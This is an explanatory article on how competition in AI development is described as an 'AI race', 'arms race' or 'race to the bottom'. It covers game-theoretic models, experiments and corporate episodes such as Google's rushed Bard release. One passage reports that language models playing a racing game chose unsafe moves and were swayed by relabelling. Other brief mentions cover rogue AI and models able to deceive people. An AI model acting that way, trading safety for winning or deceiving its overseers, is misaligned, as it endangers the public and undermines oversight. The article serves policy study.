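# "AI race" and "race to the bottom": how competition in AI development is described, modelled and disputed

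## What "AI race", "arms race" and "race to the bottom" mean

An AI race is competition between companies or states to be first to build or deploy more capable artificial intelligence (AI). People usually have in mind a handful of American companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), their Chinese rivals, and the governments of both countries. Journalists, officials and researchers also call this competition an "arms race", or a "race to the bottom" on safety. Many of them use the phrases interchangeably, but the phrases imply different outcomes and therefore different remedies.

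The claim that rivals compete, which hardly anyone disputes, is also easy to confuse with the stronger claims that competition makes AI less safe and that nobody can stop. Those claims need separate arguments, because a person can believe that competition lowers safety and still think that a law or a treaty would fix it.

### Finish lines, build-ups and falling standards

An ordinary race has a finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins. In AI, the supposed finish line is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people instead mean a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If such a line exists and coming second would be a disaster, the natural advice is to go faster. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, gave Donald Trump that advice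 just after the president's inauguration in January 2025. Wang's full-page newspaper advertisement read "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The case for speed is much weaker if there is no finish line and the leader only stays some months ahead until the others catch up.

In an arms race, states build up their forces in response to one another, with no finish line. Britain and Germany did this with battleships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union did it with nuclear weapons. The standard remedy is arms control, an agreement to limit what each side builds. The Washington Naval Treaty, for example, halted a new naval race for a time after the First World War. In the strict sense, an AI arms race means states building up military AI in response to one another, though many writers apply the term loosely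 to any AI race. Even some who take the danger seriously doubt that arms control would work for AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, judges traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and proposes other arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

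In a race to the bottom, rivals each lower a standard to avoid losing ground, and all end up worse off. The standard may be a tax rate, a labour law or an environmental rule. In AI development it is safety, such as how long a company tests a model before release or what risks it accepts. Winning does not solve the problem, because the winner has lowered the standard too. A rule that binds every competitor would help, because no one would lose ground by keeping to it. People who want their own side to win often see such a rule as a handicap, which is one reason the choice of phrase matters in policy debates.

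"Race to the top" refers to the opposite idea, that one company's better safety practices lead its rivals to match them. Anthropic uses the phrase to describe its own strategy.

### Why two careful companies might both rush

A small table can show the reasoning behind a race to the bottom. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to develop a new AI system carefully or to rush it. The numbers are invented and rate each outcome for each company, counting both profit and the risk of an accident.

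| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice, taken separately, leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. Both rushing is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own. Racing dynamics are incentives like these, which push competitors to go faster or take more risk than they would without rivals.

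A promise to be careful does not solve the problem, because each company gains a point by breaking it. A regulator can solve it with a fine that deducts more than 1 point from any company that rushes. Rushing then yields less than 3 against a careful rival and less than 1 against a rushing one, so being careful scores higher in both cases. The claim that "nobody can stop" is therefore true of the table only as long as nobody can impose the fine.

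The conclusion also depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose customers desert a company that rushes alone, so its payoff drops from 4 to 2.5. A company now does better to be careful if its rival is careful, but still does better to rush if its rival rushes. There are two equilibria, one with both companies careful and one with both rushing, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. A mistaken belief that a rival is rushing would then be enough to start the rush.

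Rushing is not obviously the right response to a reckless rival. An essay in Time describes the common worry that if "we" do not sprint, someone less responsible will, and notes that this treats AI as a classic arms race. In the table, the worry is justified, because a careful company facing a rushing one gets 1 but would get 2 by rushing too. But if an unsafe system would harm both companies whoever built it, a second reckless developer mainly adds to the danger. Rushing too could then be worth less than 1, in which case staying careful would be better. All these versions have two competitors who want to come out ahead, but they differ in how competition affects safety, which is a factual question that calling the situation a "race" does not settle.

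### Where the words come from

"Race to the bottom" came into its modern use through an argument about American company law. Each US state writes its own company law, and a business may incorporate in any state, regardless of where it operates. The encyclopedia article *Race to the bottom* traces the metaphor to the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1933 described states loosening their laws to attract incorporations as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, revived the idea in 1974 and blamed Delaware.

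Loewenstein (2000), in *Delaware as Demon*, sets out Cary's case. In January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange had incorporated in Delaware, and corporation services brought in roughly a quarter of the state's revenue. Because managers choose where a company incorporates, this revenue gave Delaware a motive to write laws that favoured managers over shareholders, and to match any state that offered managers more. Cary proposed federal minimum standards as a remedy.

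Ralph Winter, then a law professor and later a federal judge, replied to Cary in 1977. He agreed that states compete but thought Cary had overlooked investors. If a state's law lets managers abuse shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Those companies then find it more expensive to raise money, and their low share price makes a takeover more likely, in which the managers may lose their jobs. Managers therefore have their own reasons to incorporate under a law that investors like.

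Ahdieh (2009), in *Trapped in a Metaphor*, points out that Cary wrote of a "race for the bottom" and that Winter's 1977 article did not mention a race to the top, although textbooks describe their exchange as "race to the bottom" against "race to the top". Winter adopted the latter phrase in 1982. By 1989 he had softened it to a "leisurely walk" and said he was far more confident that Cary was wrong than that he himself was right about the top. Ahdieh's larger complaint is that the metaphor merged two competitions, one among states for charters and another among managers for capital, and so led scholars to spend thirty years debating the direction of a single race.

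The disagreement was about whether the people harmed by a low standard can see it and penalize those responsible. Winter thought shareholders could, through the share price. With AI, the answer probably depends on the harm. A business customer will notice an unreliable product and may buy from someone else, but bystanders hurt in an accident can't respond that way because they were never customers.

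Even in corporate law, the field that made the phrase "race to the bottom" famous, scholars dispute both the direction of the race and whether there is much of one. Looking back after twenty-five years, Loewenstein found that Delaware law had not moved steadily in favour of managers. He also doubted that states compete for charters nearly as much as Cary and Winter had both assumed. A charter is worth little to most states compared with the jobs a business brings, and few had tried to copy the specialised business court that makes Delaware attractive.

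"Arms race" came into writing about advanced AI by a different route, through speculation about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly design better successors. Some writers wanted regulation to slow the field down. Others replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and some of them cited the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, examined that reply by asking how software differs from nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) warned that because a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, states might pursue "even very dangerous research in hopes of attaining a leading position". This is close to the strict sense of an arms race, since the competitors are states and the prize is military. By the time *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom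 and Shulman, 2013) presented a mathematical model of competing development teams, "AI arms race" had acquired its loose sense, which does not require weapons.

### The military sense and its critics

The strict sense became widely known in 2015, when prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They wrote that humanity had to choose whether to "start a global AI arms race" or prevent one, and that a race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. They compared the weapons to Kalashnikov rifles because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials and would become cheap and common. The letter called for arms control in the form of a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

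Researchers had used the phrase "arms race" to argue for restraint, but others soon used it to argue for spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) quotes a US Air Force acquisition chief who warned in 2020 against falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

Heather Roff, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected to the phrase "arms race" in "The frame problem" (2019). The competition covers research, adoption and deployment in every sector of many economies, with warfare as only one part, and Roff held that this is "not really an arms race". Roff also warned, in a passage quoted in Mecklin's *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (2019), that policies made under a military frame "could escalate rivalry between states and increase the likelihood of actual conflict". The two objections are separate, because the phrase might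 be dangerous to repeat even if it were accurate.

Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, agrees with Roff but tests the label against a definition by Michael Wallace, a scholar of conflict. In 1979 Wallace defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25.

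The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capabilities and interdependence, but Scharre thinks military AI does not meet the one about spending. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In an October 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre cited a share of about 1 per cent and said, "That's not even a priority." He prefers to describe a contest of adoption, in which militaries compete to find good uses for technology available to all of them.

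Scharre's numbers support a narrower conclusion than he draws. Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows, but Scharre gives AI's share of the budget, which does not show growth. A share of 1 per cent shows that AI is not driving American defence spending, but AI spending could still be growing very fast from a small base, and in response to a rival. The figures also cover only one country, and they are hard to establish because AI is a general-purpose technology that cannot be counted like ships or missiles. Scharre notes that other scholars use different thresholds for an arms race. He is probably right on the traditional definition, but that does little to show how dangerous the competition is.

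Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is a better term than "arms race". It describes a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. In his main example, which concerns speed, one military hands decisions to machines because they react faster. Its rivals may then feel forced to follow, until all of them have less control over a war than any wanted. Stock exchanges have had similar trouble with automated trading. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but there is no authority above states that could do the same for them.

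His other worry, which he himself calls a "race to the bottom", is that a military that wants AI before its competitors may field systems it has not properly tested. In an earlier essay, CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), he argued that the real danger was that belief in a race could lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than the danger of falling behind. He therefore advises governments to invest in testing, be open about how they test, and avoid announcing an "AI arms race".

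Scharre's evidence for this is mostly by analogy. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, the US military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, because of what government investigators called "schedule pressures". That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The case shows that a military in a hurry can skip important tests, but not that foreign competition causes the hurry, since the programme manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre also acknowledges that militaries have incentives to be careful, since commanders want weapons they can trust and forces they can control.

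### One heading for armies and companies

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sort catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The "AI race" category covers both military and corporate competition. It includes autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and automated warfare, as well as companies that neglect safety to reach the market first and businesses that replace people with AI to keep up with competitors.

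They see competitive pressure as the mechanism in both. A general who keeps humans in charge of every decision may lose to one who does not, and a company that delays a product for testing may lose its customers. Both therefore accept a danger they would rather avoid, by deploying an unsafe system or ceding control to AI, and that danger falls on everyone. This is the same reasoning as in the payoff table, with armies or companies as the players. On this account, the risk can arise without malice or incompetence, and replacing a reckless leader with a responsible one would not remove it, because the successor would face the same choices.

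Grouping competition between companies with competition between states makes sense if the focus is on incentives, and it explains why so many people say "arms race" when talking about chatbots. But it can mislead people about remedies. A government can fine a company that rushes, and courts can make it pay for the damage. Rival states would have to agree to restraints and find a way to check that the others keep to them.

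## Why competing developers may cut safety: models and experiments

The payoff table assumed that a company gains by rushing. Formal models instead use assumptions about skill, luck and the value of winning to calculate how much safety rivals would give up. Many of them build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong and colleagues issued as a report in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016.

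### Racing to the Precipice

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

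A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, a weak team can rarely win by cutting safety.

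Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then face the same decision, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes/µ. But 1/n of the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Nobody wants to change course when gain and cost are equal:

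es/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so if µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Competition alone therefore does not guarantee that teams cut safety in this model. The derivation also shows why extra teams are dangerous. The gain from a small cut in safety stays the same, but each team is less likely to win and so less likely to face the added risk from its own cut.

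If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, all that matters is the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1, which is just low enough that the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting corners to overtake. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster. With µ = 2 it comes to:

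| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

In the top row, teams that don't know any team's capability take full precautions because µ and en are both 2. When each team knows only its own capability, it sets s = x/2, and the more capable team wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the average risk is 1/3. When capabilities are public, the leader takes full precautions only if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. The average risk across all cases is 5/12.

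More knowledge raises the risk here because it lets teams match their risk-taking to their position. A weak team that does not know it is weak behaves like an average one. If each team knows only its own capability, a dangerous outcome requires a weak winner, which is possible only when all the other teams are weak too. If capabilities are public, a dangerous outcome requires only that the top two teams be close, which can easily happen even when both are very capable. At µ = 10 and e = 1, two teams run a risk of 1.3 per cent with private knowledge and 9.7 per cent with public knowledge. The order can reverse when skill and enmity both matter little. At µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 0.78 with private knowledge and 0.67 with public knowledge.

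When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because it becomes less likely that every team is weak. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. If capabilities are public, the same change raises it from 9.7 to about 22 per cent.

Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so these numbers are not forecasts. The model is most useful for showing which conditions make competition dangerous. It assumes that precautions always slow development, and it leaves out customers, reputation and the courts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, notes that it also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally.

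### Repetition, luck and the number of firms

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in which developers choose between safe and unsafe development and gradually copy the most successful strategies. The result depends on how likely unsafe development is to end in disaster. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), gives figures for a short race in which skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast. If the probability of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though safety would be better for the group. Above that range developers choose safety on their own, and below it rushing is better for the group too. In a long race, developers can instead be more careful than the low risk warrants. Regulation that helps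 in one kind of race could therefore do harm in the other.

Armstrong's model also excludes luck once the teams have chosen, because the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 6, for example, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

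Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state that sacrifices safety can no longer count on winning. It also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and this outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow gap unless small leads decide the race. The finding that more information raises risk therefore applies to races that small leads decide, and whether AI development is such a race is an open question.

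The paper contrasts the space race, where a public Soviet success showed that the rivals were close, with South Africa's nuclear programme, whose secrecy helped avoid a race. These historical cases support the model less well than the algebra does, because they were chosen to illustrate it and several concern how fast a state built weapons rather than how carefully.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused. As Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition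 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This is one explanation of why executives might warn about AI and build it anyway. It also complicates proposals to ration computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into precautions.

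### When firms can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously, so each can react to the other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The firms can race at top speed or practise pacing, which means holding capabilities back so that safety work keeps up.

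The disaster rate during a race determines which of these is an equilibrium. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these thresholds, both are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a disaster rate of 0.9, a leader facing a rival that never slows down gets 0.3396 if it slows down temporarily and 0.3448 if it races. Yet both firms would be better off if both paced. As in the version of the payoff table with two equilibria, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

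Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when they are deployed, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival notices. At intermediate disaster rates, pacing can therefore be sustained only if the delay is short enough. At high rates, it can be sustained with any delay, because racing is unattractive even if it goes undetected. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay.

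This result is compatible with Armstrong's because the two concern different information. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, so they can use the information only to judge how much they would gain by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. Fudenberg and Koh noted in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), that questions of observing rivals and coordinating over time do not arise in a static race like Armstrong's. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an evaluator who confirms that a company is keeping to an agreed pace will probably also reveal how close it is to its rivals.

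Detecting a rival's decision faster does not always help, either. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational enough ever to stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

### What one calibrated model implies

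*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three labs. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research. The more a lab devotes to capability research, the sooner it reaches expert-surpassing AI and the less safety knowledge it has by then.

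When the labs race, they put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they put in 0.06 per cent, finish in 69 months and face a 6 per cent risk. The rule nearly halts capability research, and progress continues mainly because total computing power doubles every six months.

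Most of these inputs are illustrative assumptions, including the speed of the race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the commercial contest so that racing labs would choose the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how large the commercial incentive would have to be to explain an 18-month race, and what a rule would then achieve. It does not show that competition produces such a race. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no commercial contest, however strong, makes labs choose the assumed speed.

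In the model, one careful lab can do little on its own. If a single lab adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm would slow the others. The models agree that one firm's restraint slows its rivals in this case, but not necessarily on how much. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can even make rivals speed up if the prize is modest.

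Gan also considers audits that do not limit speed, like those in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. He models stricter audits by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power. Racing labs respond by raising their share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, because going faster has become less dangerous. The risk still falls substantially, to 54 per cent, but the race does not slow down. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would be 4 per cent. Gan does not model how well auditors detect problems, or what would happen if they could block a release.

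### Races in the laboratory

All these models assume that developers respond to incentives in a calculating way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people race each other in a game. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the payoffs. The player in front at the end won 100, compared with at most 2.4 for a single round, but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

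The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The payoffs may partly explain this. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize, and even at the 90 per cent maximum, that move carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

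The paper's title is based on exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After both players had played Safe, those who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when opening moves were excluded (p = 0.113).

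A larger limitation is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so the experiment cannot show how much safer people's choices would have been without a race. The setback also affected only a winner who had taken the risk, whereas in Armstrong's model a disaster ruins everyone.

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models and added versions with three to five players. They first tested the models' understanding of the game and found that a model could recall the rules well but be poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Relabelling the moves without changing the rules could also change the models' choices. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play reacted differently to rivals and to their own position in the race. Adding competitors had no consistent effect.

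Games like these can test whether a proposed mechanism, such as copying a reckless rival, operates when the experimenter controls everything else. They cannot measure how strong that mechanism is in a company, where boards, lawyers, customers and employees all influence a decision that may take months. The experiment with people modestly supports the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals. The experiment with language models is better evidence about how the models behave than about how companies do.

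### When safety becomes a collective action problem

Competing companies also have ordinary reasons to make safe products, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from these. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. These pressures can raise the "bottom" in a race to the bottom to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept, as they have in many industries.

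Safety becomes a collective action problem when pressure from customers, liability law and regulators is too weak to make companies invest enough in precautions. That pressure could fall well short for AI, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and bystanders have no purchases to withhold. Liability deters poorly if the damage would exceed everything the company owns, and regulators may know much less about the technology than the companies do. How far investment falls short also depends on how close the race is and how much each place in it is worth. The argument holds even if safety work speeds up development, as long as other uses of the money would speed it up more.

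Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation easier. Companies are more likely to be careful if they trust their rivals to be careful too, gain more when everyone is careful (the 3s in the payoff table), lose less by being careful alone (the 1), gain less by rushing alone (the 4), and lose more when everyone rushes (the 2s). Trust matters most when there are two equilibria. In the original table, trust isn't enough to make companies careful unless the payoffs also change.

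They suggest that companies could change these factors by correcting false beliefs about one another's intentions, working jointly on safety research, opening more of their development to outside oversight, and rewarding those who keep to high standards. Joint research makes it easier for a company to be careful, and oversight gives each company a reason to believe that the others are being careful too.

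## Competition between AI companies: race to the bottom or race to the top

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

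In Armstrong's model, a promise like this would lower enmity. A team that expects to join the winner loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut safety. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI, and it would have to make that decision when winning looked most valuable. In the same document, OpenAI committed itself to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because it thought policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it planned to compete until the late stage and only then give way.

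OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, left the promise out of a newer set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He instead expected OpenAI to work at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which a company can do without giving up its lead.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than a million people used it in its first five days. Google had similar technology but had kept most of it from the public, including Meena, a chatbot it announced in 2020 and then judged too risky to release. In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red", and by late March 2023 both Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had launched chatbots. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance," in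 an interview quoted by Fortune (2023).

A company can speed up by adding staff or by dropping checks that achieve little, so none of this shows that safety fell. When Altman declared his own "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini had overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks, he moved resources away from other planned products. That made OpenAI faster without necessarily making it less careful. Better evidence of a race to the bottom would be a company lowering a standard or overriding an objection to launch sooner.

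Before releasing a product, Google scores it in categories such as child safety and fairness, its term for reducing bias. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, suggested compromises to speed up releases. Products would still have to score 100 per cent on child safety, but 80 or 85 per cent might be enough on fairness, instead of 99.

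In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release of Google's chatbot, Bard. One employee who had tested it complained that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai deleted the reviewers' recommendation and played down the risks. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today, includes her reply that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to launch an experiment, and that she had added risks to their list. Senior leaders approved a limited release with disclaimers.

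The evidence about Microsoft is more mixed. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote to colleagues that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later", because the first company to launch a product wins in the long run. Microsoft laid off the remaining members of its Ethics and Society team that month. But it had moved most of the team to other groups in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and it said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

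Google is the more persuasive case because the same company held back one chatbot and then, after a rival's success, released another over its reviewers' objections. But competition may not be the only reason for the change. ChatGPT's popularity also suggested that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, and much of Google's earlier caution had been about bad publicity. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out, thought Google had simply lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. The reports also rely heavily on current and former employees, many of them unhappy. The dangers in these reports are bias, falsehoods and bad advice, so the reports alone do not show that competition would also make companies careless about catastrophes.

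Customers did not obviously reward caution, either. Meta had released a chatbot called Blenderbot three months before ChatGPT, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said it was boring "because it was made safe", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Askell and colleagues had counted on customers to punish unsafe products, but if LeCun was right, customers punished Blenderbot for being safe.

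Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had an early version of its Claude model before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). *Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that makes a stated intention believable because the sender gives something up by taking it. The delay may have made Anthropic's caution more credible, but the rush began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

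### The argument for a pause

The best-known demand for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March and signed by more than 31,000 people. It described AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

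The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange such a pause quickly. These conditions follow from the payoff table, in which a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that carry on. Verification would assure each company that the others had stopped.

No leading developer paused. The institute's later Statement on Superintelligence, published in September 2025, has no fixed time limit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

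Amodei rejected the 2023 proposal because he saw little use for the extra time, which is a different reason from the one the payoff table suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 could hardly deceive people or act on their own, so studying them to learn how to control powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks that current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

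This is a reasonable objection to pausing for the sake of technical research, but the letter's signatories also wanted new regulators, auditing and liability rules. Governments could have worked on those in 2023 however weak the models were.

### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic's alternative is to compete and try to change what the competition rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a race to the top as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He stresses that this is different from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented recruits, and sometimes customers, so rivals have a reason to match them. Published risk analyses also help the public oversee the industry.

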